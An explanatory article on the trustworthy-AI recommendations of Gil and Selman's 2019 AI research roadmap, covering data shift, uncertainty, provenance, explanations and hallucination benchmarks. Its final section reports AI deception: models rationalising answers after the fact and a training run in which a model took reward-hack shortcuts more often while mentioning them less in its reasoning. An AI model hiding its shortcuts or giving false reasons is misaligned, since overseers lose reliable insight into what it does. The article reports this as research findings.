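# Trustworthy and responsible AI in Yolanda Gil's 20-year AI research roadmap

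## The roadmap and Yolanda Gil's view of responsible AI

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, by Gil and Selman (2019), is a plan for American research in artificial intelligence (AI) up to about 2040. Its sponsors were the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which helps computing researchers agree on research aims and present them to government, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society with more than 4,000 members. Most of the plan covers what AI systems should become able to do, but a substantial part covers whether people can rely on them and who is responsible when they fail.

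For that part, trustworthy AI means AI whose users have good reason to rely on it and can tell when they should not. Responsible AI refers to the duties of the people who build, deploy and oversee the systems. The roadmap uses these terms more loosely, and its summary also applies "responsible" to the behaviour of machines.

Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), led the roadmap effort with Bart Selman of Cornell University. She researches AI that helps scientists analyse data and record how they reached their results, and she was president of AAAI from 2018 to 2020. Gruet (2025), in *Cloudwalkers cast highlight*, follows her from the Spanish countryside to graduate school at Carnegie Mellon, then to USC's Information Sciences Institute, where she helped build early software agents that could explain themselves.

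### How the roadmap came about

The CCC approached AAAI's leadership, and Gil and Selman designed three workshops. The first, in November 2018, covered integrated intelligence, which means combining separate abilities in a single system. Gil told Dawson (2019), in *Glimpsing into the Future of AI*, that some robots vacuum and some AI systems talk, but getting those abilities to work together is very hard. The second workshop, in early January 2019, covered how people and AI systems communicate and collaborate, and trust and responsibility was one of its research priorities. The third, a week later, was on self-aware learning, or systems that can recognize the limits of what they have learned. Gil's example was a system that does not apply a lesson because it has seen too few cases.

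Ninety-one researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partners took part. They worked in full sessions and in small groups. Some groups were organised around social needs such as healthcare, and others around technical problems. For each research area, the researchers wrote a 20-year stretch goal with milestones, mostly at five, ten and 15 years. The five-year milestones were due in 2024.

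More than 500 people attended a town hall on a preliminary version of the roadmap at the AAAI conference on January 28, 2019. The CCC posted a draft summary in March, the organisers sent out the full draft for comment in May, and the final roadmap appeared on August 6. The acknowledgements thank Stuart Russell for advice and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley group he founded, for its input.

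The roadmap is the work of a committee. Gil attended all three workshops and her name is on the cover, but evidence of her personal opinions has to come from her own talks and interviews.

The two summaries show how the text changed between March and August. In March, Gil and Selman wrote that the spread of AI had exposed a need for systems that are "fair and trustworthy as well as more competent about the world". In August, they asked for systems that are "fair, explainable, trustworthy, and secure". They moved competence to the next sentence, which is about what future systems should be able to do, and added the word "ethically" there. The March summary mentioned "responsible and trustworthy behaviors", and in August they added that users should be able to correct those behaviours directly. They also added a phrase about measuring uncertainty to the entry on learning.

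The recommendations also changed between March and August. In March, policy, law and safety engineering were mentioned only in half a line about the curriculum. By August, ethics and policy had their own entry, and trust and responsibility were possible themes for a national research centre. The organisers report that they took in numerous suggestions over this period but do not say who made which, so it is unknown who prompted any particular change. Overall, a general wish for trustworthiness became a somewhat longer list of things that researchers could work on.

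### Finding V: the market came first

Six findings support the recommendations, and five make a case for investment: AI could bring large benefits, research needs bigger and longer projects, universities lack the resources of companies, talent is short, and other countries are already spending. The other, Finding V, is a complaint that new AI technologies had gone to market quickly, before their developers had applied systems engineering, principles of safe design or best practices, or considered the effects on society.

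The participants were worried mainly because these systems were already being used in criminal justice, predictive policing, credit, employment, college admissions, the evaluation of students and teachers, self-driving vehicles and national security. In such settings AI can speed up decisions, but it can also change who makes them and for whom. On social media, AI was already filtering what people saw, mostly without their noticing.

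The participants therefore argued that work on responsibility should be "an integral part of AI research and development" and not be left to a later audit of finished systems. If an auditor finds that a finished credit-scoring system treats two groups differently, the designers have already settled on their data and objective, and banks may already depend on the product. A team that checks for this at the design stage can still choose other data or drop the project. Finding V leaves room for dropping it, since the participants wanted researchers to state clearly the settings in which an AI system might do more harm than good. They also wanted research into which practices work, and into the laws and institutions that would make people follow them.

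The roadmap gives little evidence for this finding. It names areas of use but no incidents, cites no studies, and gives no count of deployments that skipped safety work. The finding is best read as testimony from people who knew the field well.

The participants also argued that universities are the natural place for this work, because computing there is close to the social sciences and humanities, and because the incentives of companies and universities were diverging. This argument is easier to dispute. Forty-one of the 50 organisations at the workshops were academic, so the conclusion is unsurprising. It also fits awkwardly with the demand that engineers address safety while they are still designing a product. That work has to happen inside companies, which, according to the roadmap, hold most of the data, computing power and engineering staff. University research can reach companies only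 through the people universities train or through places where both sides can test systems together, and the recommendations provide for both.

### Five fields and four kinds of remedy

Most of the recommendations on responsibility are in the workforce chapter. The participants divided AI ethics and policy into five fields and named the other disciplines each would need.

| Field | What it covers | Disciplines to involve |
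|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Responsible use, human values, bias, profiling, universal access, fairness, accountability and transparency | Philosophy, sociology, economics, science and technology studies, anthropology, law |
| AI privacy | Collecting, using and protecting sensitive data; AI that identifies or tracks people | Psychology and human factors, systems engineering, public policy, law |
| AI safety | Reliable operation and prevention of damage | Industrial and systems engineering |
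| AI policy | Law and regulation for AI in different sectors | Public policy, government, law |
| AI trust | High-stakes decisions, accountability, individual rights, public perception of AI | Psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy |

The five fields overlap. Accountability comes under both ethics and trust, and privacy is its own field as well as part of ethics. Trust is the oddest of the five because it covers a person's rights in a high-stakes decision and also the public's misconceptions about AI, and the disciplines listed for it do not include law. Safety is the only field for which the right-hand column lists engineers alone.

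Education comes first among the remedies. The participants wanted AI taught from kindergarten to postgraduate level, with a significant part of the teaching at every level devoted to safety, privacy, control, reliability and trust. They wanted these subjects taught throughout the computer science curriculum rather than only in a separate course, presumably so that students meet each ethical question alongside the technique that raises it. They thought professional certificates should cover ethics too, especially for jobs that involve high-stakes decisions. They also wanted incentives for students to enter interdisciplinary fields such as AI safety engineering.

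Another proposal was to build measuring instruments into AI systems, to describe in numbers how a system behaves and how much it decides by itself. The proposal has three parts: probes, which take readings from a system; indicators, which are the things to observe; and metrics, which turn the observations into numbers. In a lending system, for instance, the probe might be a log of every decision, the indicator the refusals in each group of applicants, and the metric the gap between the groups. The participants warned that the effects of a metric are hard to anticipate, and that a single metric can easily miss harms that arise in complicated ways. For example, a lender could close the gap in refusals and still charge one group more.

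The roadmap therefore places measurement within a wider framework of law, policy and enforcement. New laws would determine who is responsible when an AI system is involved and the consequences of a violation. Regulation would define desirable and permissible uses in each sector. Enforcement would involve auditing, tracking compliance and detecting bad outcomes. The roadmap offers a short agenda for research on governance, but it drafts no rules and names no agency to carry out this work.

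In the chapter on infrastructure, the participants proposed national research centres, each with about $100 million a year for at least ten years. That would pay for roughly 100 full-time faculty members, 50 visiting fellows, 200 AI engineers and 500 students, along with their computers. By comparison, the Allen Institute for AI, one of the few centres with long-term funding at the time, had a little over 40 senior researchers and 60 support staff. The proposal includes a "Center on AI Trust and Responsibility" as an example and lists "fair and trustworthy AI" among possible themes, alongside assistive robotics and cognitive architectures, but it reserves no share of the money for work on trust.

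Alongside the centres, the roadmap proposed mission-driven laboratories in working settings such as hospitals, homes and schools, also at about $100 million a year each. They would, among other things, test the safety, security and reliability of AI systems before wide adoption, which is the closest the roadmap comes to a direct answer to Finding V. The participants recognised that these laboratories would raise ethical questions of their own, such as whether a patient could opt out and whether an experimental hospital could be the only one in an urban neighbourhood or a rural area.

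The National Science Foundation (NSF), whose grants supported the roadmap, later funded centres with a similar name, the NSF AI Research Institutes. In a statement on the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, NSF promised new institutes for foundational AI and for applications in fields such as health and education.

### Gil in her own voice

Six weeks after the release, Dawson asked Gil whether people were right to worry about AI. Gil answered that AI creates new problems of security, trust and ethics when people use it in a particular sector. Her "first concern" was "the humans who deploy and operate AI systems", ahead of the systems themselves. She said many deployments did not include safety engineering or ethical thinking about the particular use, and she wanted much more investment in both. She pointed to the roadmap's call for new degrees and careers in AI ethics and safety, and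 added that these issues were not a problem for AI researchers alone.

Much of what Gil says here restates Finding V, but the ranking is her own. Her ranking also explains her choice of remedies, because someone who thinks the danger comes from operators will turn first to training, professional standards and policy.

Another of Gil's answers to Dawson fits this view. She said the greatest myth about AI comes from human generosity, because people start to imagine that a machine understands them when it says "hello". She advised users to think critically about what a system can do. A system can work exactly as designed and still cause harm if the person in charge of it believes it understands more than it does.

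A year earlier, Gil had instead emphasised the design of AI systems. In an interview that Fox News carried in 2018, soon after she became president of AAAI, she said there was a strong responsibility to design systems that behave ethically and encourage ethical behaviour in others. She wanted ethics within AI "at every level", including mechanisms that let a system respond ethically to events and an understanding of when it could do harm. She placed this duty on researchers, who she thought should take the lead "rather than letting circumstances shape AI". However, when asked for her three main objectives as president, she named closer links with industry, a more diverse membership, and outreach to schools and other professions. She discussed ethics when the interviewer brought up an initiative of her predecessor's, which she promised to continue.

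Gil's presidential address of February 2020 was about AI as a partner in research. *Will AI write scientific papers in the future?* covers responsibility in one of seven principles for what she calls thoughtful AI systems. This "ethics principle" is about responsible behaviour in the machine, in particular the ability to recognise its uncertainty and limitations and convey them when it makes a decision or acts. A scientist needs this information to judge how far to believe a finding that an AI assistant reports. Gil took the principles from a paper she published in 2017, so her interest in what the system itself should do began before the 2019 interview and continued after it. Her invited talk at AAAI's 2026 conference was also about science. AIhub's *#AAAI2026 invited talk* (2026) describes research workflows and the need to preserve knowledge, and does not mention responsibility.

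Gil also co-chairs the AI Index, Stanford University's annual collection of data on AI. In April 2026 she discussed the latest edition on a Brookings panel, *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026). She described working with engineers who specialise in the safety of medical devices, patients and aircraft, and who have a whole methodology for measuring and understanding a complex system. "We have nothing like that in AI," she said. She added that researchers know very little about how to characterise the behaviour a system has learned, tell when it is entering a risky state, or prevent it from doing so.

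This goes further than her 2019 complaint that deployers were skipping a stage of safety engineering, which implied that the stage existed. By 2026 she was saying that much of the method does not exist yet for AI. A regulator can tell a careless operator to do better, but that doesn't help a careful operator who has no way to measure the system. The methods Gil found missing are also close to the probes, indicators and metrics that the roadmap's participants had asked for. Hers is one informed opinion, not a survey of the research, but she co-chaired the roadmap, and her view suggests that this recommendation had made little progress in seven years. On the same panel, Elham Tabassi, who directs the AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, agreed that the field lacks the right methods. She thought AI agents would make matters harder, since the same agent can start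 twice from the same point and end up in different places.

Gil's view of the technology had also changed. In 2019 she warned that AI systems seem more capable than they are. At Brookings she said of recent progress, "I expected a plateau at some point, and it's not happening", and called it miraculous after 40 years as a researcher. This progress is uncomfortable for someone who thinks that safety methods trail behind capabilities, because the gap widens each year without a plateau.

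Gil still addressed the human side of AI. When an audience member asked about government agencies that had adopted AI too fast, she replied that there are well-known methods for introducing a technology into an organisation, but not everyone follows them. She blamed her own profession for doing a "horrible job" of helping the public understand computing. She also repeated a hope that had been the title of a podcast page a year earlier, *My hope for AI is that it will make us better people* (Moothedath, 2025). She explained that AI exposes human biases clearly and in numbers, and that people who see their own biases this way may improve. She gave no evidence that this was happening.

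Gil has been careful about regulation. She told the Brookings audience that she was no policy expert, that mistakes would be made, and that having a policy was still better than having none. In July 2026 Ballon, in *AI in 2026*, asked her whether AI needs tighter rules. She answered that it perhaps needs not more regulation "but smarter regulation", because a medical device, a tutoring chatbot and a self-driving car carry very different risks, just as nuclear plants and aircraft autopilots do. The roadmap's participants had wanted rules by sector for much the same reason. But such rules depend on someone being able to judge a system's risk, and Gil said in the same interview that companies routinely publish how well their models perform but report far less consistently on safety and reliability.

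## When a machine-learning system can be trusted: robustness, uncertainty and provenance

To judge a system's risk, people first have to know what its designers took for granted. Gil and Selman start there in the part of the roadmap called "Trustworthy Learning". A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them, and it usually rests on four assumptions:

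- The training data give a representative picture of the problem.
- The measurements are accurate and the labels correct.
- The designers have formulated the problem properly.
- The solution space, meaning the set of models that the learning algorithm can choose from, contains an accurate model that the algorithm can find.

The roadmap also lists four threats to trust. The most common is flawed or shifted data. Data shift, which AI safety researchers call distributional shift, is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it processes in use. It happens, for example, when a hospital for military veterans adopts a system trained at a university hospital. The participants thought training data and data in use hardly ever match fully.

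Another threat is that designers may formulate the problem wrongly or choose the wrong model. They often assume that each case is independent of the others, which fails when there are trends, as in an epidemic. The participants considered these errors more serious than data shift because the designers may have to set up the whole problem again.

In an adversarial attack, someone can deliberately poison the training data, change the learning software, or alter the examples that the finished system receives. An error planted in a face recognition system could let an intruder into a restricted building. The participants saw a related threat in ordinary self-interest, such as sellers who try to get a recommender system to rank their products higher.

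The last threat is complexity, since neither programmers nor users can directly understand a large neural network. This makes it harder to notice when one of the four assumptions fails, though complexity doesn't itself cause any of them to fail.

### An illustration: a test changes hospitals

A hypothetical diagnostic model has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90 of every 100 people who have a disease, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it clears 95 of every 100 people who do not. Its designers tested it in a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, but a hospital where only 2% have it then buys the model.

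| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| True positives | 90 | 18 |
| False positives | 45 | 49 |
| All positive results | 135 | 67 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 67% | 27% |

The model is as good as before at telling sick patients from healthy ones. But the second hospital has far fewer sick patients, a difference statisticians call a prevalence shift, so most of the model's positive results there are false alarms. The roadmap offers four strategies against threats to trust, and each would deal with this shift differently.

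A developer with complete control over a system and its data can avoid most cyberattacks and some bias in data collection. Such control would not help in this case, because nobody tampered with anything and no developer controls who falls ill. The participants acknowledged that control does not address data shift. They also doubted that developers could have complete control in many settings, since data come from the outside world.

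**Robustness.** Engineers build bridges with a margin of safety, so that they survive loads somewhat above the expected one. The developer could similarly set the model to require stronger evidence before it flags anyone. If this lowered sensitivity to 80% and raised specificity to 99%, the second hospital would get 16 true positives and about 10 false ones, and a positive result would be right 62% of the time. However, the model would miss 20 sick patients in the first hospital instead of 10. The margin is also limited. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a positive result would be right only about 14% of the time. Attackers are harder to guard against because they look for inputs that the designer did not consider. To address such attacks, the participants suggested research on game theory and on models that depend on their inputs in simpler ways.

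**Detect and repair.** Software could watch the share of positive results, which falls from 135 to 67 per 1,000. This is visible before anyone knows who was really ill. If sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, the new prevalence follows:

(0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

Bayes' rule corrects this problem. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90/0.05, or 18. In the first hospital, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 2 to 1, a 67% probability of disease. In the second, they rise from 1 to 49 to 18 to 49, a 27% probability.

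However, this works only if only the prevalence has changed. Suppose that 3% of the second hospital's patients have the disease, but at an earlier stage, so that sensitivity falls to 60%. The model would miss 12 of every 30 sick patients but still produce about 67 positive results, so the software would again estimate a prevalence of 2%.

The model could report a probability instead of just "positive", and a doctor who sees 27% will probably order another test. But a model that learned its probabilities in the first hospital will still report 67% in the second, where the correct figure is 27%. Explaining which symptoms led to the result would not reveal the error either, because the symptoms mean the same thing in both hospitals and only the number of sick patients differs.

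### Competence models and kinds of uncertainty

The participants wanted every AI system to have a competence model, which describes the conditions under which its output is accurate. The diagnostic model's competence model would record that the 67% figure holds only where about one patient in ten has the disease. A full competence model would also cover gaps in the training data, weaknesses in how the system represents what it has learned, and possible errors in the learning algorithm.

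Such a model has to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. A second hospital that does not know its own prevalence has epistemic uncertainty, which checking its records would reduce. Even once it knows the prevalence, a doctor cannot tell whether a patient with a positive result is one of the 18 or one of the 49, and running the model on more patients will not change that. A different test might separate the sick from the healthy, so which uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what the system measures.

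The open category problem is an extreme case of data shift in which a system encounters something absent from its training data, such as a new disease. A classifier that divides all its confidence among the diseases in its training data must label the new disease as one of them, and may do so with high confidence. The roadmap suggests that systems detect the novelty and then learn the new category from very few examples.

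The participants wrote that for data shift and wrong modelling assumptions there were "essentially no existing methods for uncertainty quantification". That is too strong for the hospital example, which Bayes' rule solves once someone knows the prevalence, but it is fairer for open categories. They set these targets:

| Due | Uncertainty | Provenance (the record of where data came from) |
|---|---|---|
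| 5 years (2024) | Researchers understand the sources of data and model error well in theory, and can quantify uncertainty for basic cases of data shift | At least two disciplines have developed standards with their stakeholders |
| 10 years (2029) | Algorithms detect most forms of flawed data and compensate where possible; methods quantify uncertainty for all forms of data shift and some formulation errors | Most scientific and engineering fields use standards; at least two have shared, durable repositories |
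| 15 years (2034) | Algorithms detect many forms of formulation error and adapt to them | All leading machine-learning toolkits support the standards; most fields have shared repositories |
| Stretch goal (2040) | Every AI system maintains a model of its own competence and uncertainty | Many fields maintain and test their repositories; virtually all commercial systems use provenance |

### The five-year uncertainty milestone

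A prevalence shift is one of the most basic kinds of data shift, so it is a fair test of the 2024 milestone. Methods for handling it exist. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a tool that predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory cultures are ready. A hospital can enter its local rate of resistance, and the tool adjusts each prediction much as in the example above. Its developers trained the model on three sites at a time and applied it to a fourth. Their correction assumes that sites differ in how common resistance is, but not in what resistant or susceptible cases look like.

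Researchers can also design guarantees that hold when prevalence changes. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) tested eleven language models on accept-or-reject decisions, with a 5% limit on disagreement among the decisions the method certified. The researchers then varied the share of "reject" cases from 5% to 50%. When they set the limit for the average case, the worst model exceeded it at every share, with disagreement rates between 5.7% and 9.5%. When they set it separately for each class of decision, the worst rates stayed between 2.7% and 3.9%. This guarantee also requires the cases within each class to stay similar.

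In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. To detect shifts in the data, they compared the model's outputs for earlier and new patients, which they could do before knowing which of the new patients had died. They found shifts between age groups, between types of hospital, and in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. Retraining the model when they detected a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic.

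Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones. The roadmap's example of a university system used in a veterans' hospital is a transfer in the direction that worked in Toronto, so the problem there may be less severe than the participants thought. The Toronto results come from a simulation on past records, so they don't show how well staff would act on such alarms.

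Identifying the type of dataset shift is harder than detecting that a shift has occurred. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a method that distinguishes changes in prevalence from changes in the images themselves. With 500 test images, it recognised changes in how the images were acquired 89% of the time on average. When prevalence changed as well, its accuracy with 1,000 images was 100% on one dataset but 77% and 79% on two others. These errors matter because recalibrating for the wrong kind of shift can make a model's probabilities worse, according to the review *Agentic systems in computational pathology*.

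Ordinary practice lags behind these methods. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews a study of seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their risk estimates became less accurate. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) tested a standard method for correcting the confidence of models that detect pneumonia in children. The researchers fitted the correction on one dataset and applied it to another, as happens when a hospital buys a finished product. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell only from 0.172 to 0.169, and it widened in 9 of 26 runs. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) concludes from earlier work that common development methods still do too little about prevalence shift.

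The milestone required researchers to develop methods for basic cases, not to put them into use, and by that standard they met it. The theoretical half is only partly complete. Researchers know which repair suits which shift, but they cannot always identify the shift in real data. Nearly all this evidence is medical, and results in other fields are mixed. For example, the training method in *CALIBER* (2026) made language models' confidence more accurate on unfamiliar questions, but its developers still call the problem challenging.

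### Whether language models know what they do not know

At its simplest, the 2040 goal of a system that can assess its own competence means that a chatbot should say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), built for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests this with difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models get no search tools and are told to answer only if confident.

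The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly correctly, or declined to answer. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model answered half of those questions wrongly, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

In late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, although only one model answered more questions correctly than it did.

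A user sees only the answers a model gives and wants to know how many are right, which can be estimated from the published scores. The test's main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5 had an index of 48, so it must have answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly. Carbon answered 58% correctly and about 5% wrongly. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 79% of the answers from Opus were right, against 93% of those from Carbon, so a user had better reason to believe Carbon even though Opus answered more questions correctly.

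A low rate alone doesn't prove competence, since a model could reach 0% by declining every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, at 1%. The test also covers only recall from memory, but people often use these models with a search engine.

Still, Gemini's results show that a leading model can answer many questions correctly and rarely guess. It is less certain why other models guess so much more. Jackson and colleagues point to benchmarks that count only right answers, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. They also found that a model's general ability does not reliably predict how often it guesses. If they are right, improving general ability will not be enough to reduce guessing, and developers will have to train models to guess less and score them on it. The roadmap's goal was for every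 AI system to detect its own limits, and in late 2026 the leading systems differ by a factor of about 15 in how often they guess.

### Provenance and Gil's work on it

Data provenance is the record of how people selected, measured and labelled data. It can reveal data shift directly. The roadmap gives the example of a new sensor that rescales its readings. Statistical monitoring would show only that the numbers look different, but with a record of the upgrade, engineers could convert the new values to the old scale and keep the model. The participants noted that training sets with good provenance were rare.

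Gil had worked on provenance long before the roadmap. In September 2009 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, set up a provenance group with her as chair. W3C's *Overview of Provenance on the Web* (2010) illustrates the purpose of provenance with an "Oh, yeah?" button, proposed by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee. Readers who lost trust in a page would press it to get reasons for believing the page. The group defined provenance as a record of the "entities and processes involved in producing and delivering or otherwise influencing" something. It distinguished provenance from trust. A record gives people a basis for judging whether to trust something, but the record itself may be incomplete, wrong or fraudulent.

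Gil's group collected more than 30 use cases, compared ten existing vocabularies and did the preparatory work for a standard. She was the first-named editor of its final report, Gil, Cheney and colleagues' *Provenance XG Final Report* (2010). A successor group chaired by Paul Groth and Luc Moreau then wrote the standard, PROV, according to W3C's *Paul Groth and Luc Moreau on Provenance* (2013). Gil co-edited the introduction for newcomers, Gil and Miles' *PROV Model Primer* (2013).

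PROV was six years old when the roadmap called for provenance standards. It does not meet the five-year milestone by itself, because it was deliberately designed not to be specific to any field. A hospital can use it to record that a laboratory processed a blood sample, but PROV does not specify which facts about the sample a medical record must contain. The milestone required at least two disciplines to settle such questions with the people who use their data, and it is uncertain whether they did so by 2024.

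The Toronto study shows why settling them is difficult. In February 2015, two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. Subasri and colleagues found that this upgrade caused no data shift. At another hospital, changes in how often two other blood tests were done did cause shifts, and the model's predictions worsened for several groups of patients. A provenance record that covered only equipment would have included the harmless upgrade but not the harmful changes, so a useful standard would also have to cover how doctors order tests.

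Privacy makes it harder still, because the researchers had to withhold the hospitals' names, so an outsider cannot connect these changes to a particular hospital. Gil's W3C group anticipated this conflict in 2010, when it listed the privacy of provenance records among its concerns and planned for cases where an organisation releases only part of a record.

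## Explanation, user control, persuasion and privacy

Provenance records mainly serve engineers and auditors, but most people who rely on an AI system see only its answers. The roadmap's "Meaningful Interaction" section is about these people. In it, Gil and Selman illustrate the research with short stories of what AI could do by 2040.

In Vignette 13, Susan comes home to an eviction notice that gives her 24 hours to clear her apartment. She asks her AI assistant to find short-term housing. The assistant knows her lease has eight months left, so it asks whether something is wrong. It finds the tenancy law for her city and state, picks out the passages on eviction and explains them in language she can follow. It offers to connect her with legal aid in the morning, and with people who have fought evictions or rented from the same landlord.

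The participants require this assistant to act entirely for Susan, with no outside manipulation. It must base its advice directly on the laws and make the connection to them clear. It must also state the risks and its own uncertainty. It must not reveal the eviction without her explicit approval, because the news could do her lasting harm.

These conditions can conflict with other people's interests. The tenants who could help Susan may not have shared their experiences widely, and an assistant that acts only for her could tell her more than they would like. The participants noticed this, but left the assistant to decide what to share and when.

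They set these targets for systems that deal with people:

| | 5 years (2024) | 10 years (2029) | 15 years (2034) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Systems explain their recommendations and actions concisely and understandably | Systems compare alternatives by confidence and risk; explanations measurably increase trust | An untrained person can understand a new system from its explanations |
| User control | Users can correct undesirable behaviour | Systems convey uncertainty and let users intervene | Systems tell users when their behaviour changes significantly |
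| Persuasion | Systems follow ethical guidelines when knowingly persuading users | Systems notify users when others are persuading them against their preferences | Systems detect and control malicious persuasion |
| Choice over data | Methods exist to explain what data a system collects and needs | Audits show how each stream of data affects predictions | Methods ensure privacy when systems combine speech, vision and other sensors |
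| Protection of data | Systems that use voice and vision preserve privacy | Interfaces work at different levels of privacy | Systems use differential privacy, trusted code or local processing |

### Explanations and appropriate trust

A model is interpretable if a person can inspect it and then predict its responses. A short checklist for scoring loan applications qualifies, but a large neural network does not. An explanation is a presentation, such as an argument or a picture, that lets a person predict how a system will respond. It can accompany a model that nobody could read directly, but it can also be inaccurate.

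The participants wanted researchers to distinguish explanations for recourse, for understanding and for persuasion. They did not elaborate, but suppose a landlord's screening software rejects Susan's next application. An explanation for recourse would tell her that the eviction counted against her and how to dispute the record. An explanation for understanding would show how much weight the software gives to evictions and to income. An explanation for persuasion would be designed to make her accept the refusal, perhaps by mentioning how many factors the software considers, and it could work even if it gave her nothing to act on.

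The ten-year milestone, that explanations should measurably increase trust, does not distinguish between these purposes. The participants also asked for "appropriate levels of trust", which means that people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. They cited research showing that an explanation's length alone can affect whether people believe an AI system, so a developer might reach the milestone just by writing longer explanations.

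A year later, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) tested whether explanations improve decisions. Dan Weld, who had been a workshop chair for the roadmap, was a coauthor. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but in those studies the AI alone did better than people working with it, so people could improve by agreeing with it more often. This study used questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

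They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether 50 reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some participants worked alone and others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short argument. Each condition had about 100 participants. Those judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they were more than 90% accurate, so copying the AI was not enough, because it was right 84% of the time.

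On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding highlighted words as an explanation resulted in 88% accuracy, not significantly different from 89%. Explanations brought no significant gain over confidence on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, however, explaining the AI's choice raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes.

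Participants still liked the best explanations, which were written by experts and included a counterargument when the AI was unsure. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. User surveys could therefore show progress even when users' decisions had not improved.

Explanations can increase a user's trust in an AI while making the user's judgments less accurate. In a made-up example, an AI is right about 84 of 100 reviews. Without explanations, a user accepts 76 of its correct recommendations and 8 of its 16 wrong ones. The user therefore judges 84 reviews correctly, counting the 8 wrong recommendations rejected. With explanations, the user accepts 80 correct recommendations and 13 wrong ones, and judges 83 reviews correctly (80 accepted and 3 rejected). The user now accepts 93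 recommendations instead of 84 and makes one more mistake, but this would still count as success under the milestone.

Chatbots add explanations to their answers by default, so this problem now affects far more people. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions with prepared answers attributed to a fictional model. They varied whether the answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, though only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

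These results support the design in Vignette 13, where Susan can trace the advice to the law, more than they support the trust milestone. But sources help only if they are accurate and people check them. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which participants rarely clicked on links and another in which AI search engines frequently gave inaccurate sources.

The wider evidence on how explanations affect reliance is conflicting, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The paper compares the usual explanations, which support a verdict, with ones that explain why the model is unsure. The second kind may reduce over-reliance by pointing out inconsistencies in an answer.

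### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The explanations in Kim's experiment gave reasons why an answer was correct, which may differ from how the model reached it. The roadmap's five-year milestone was for systems to give the specific reasons for their actions. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written reasoning can omit the real reasons or give different ones.

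*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured how often models rationalised an answer after the fact. The rate was 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned at length. Some models also used subtly illogical steps to make a guess at a hard mathematics problem look like a rigorous proof.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that penalized the model for "reward hacks", which are shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts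 in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, such words stayed about as frequent as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating less. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning was worth reading, but it would have been a mistake to treat reasoning that mentioned no shortcut as proof that there was none.

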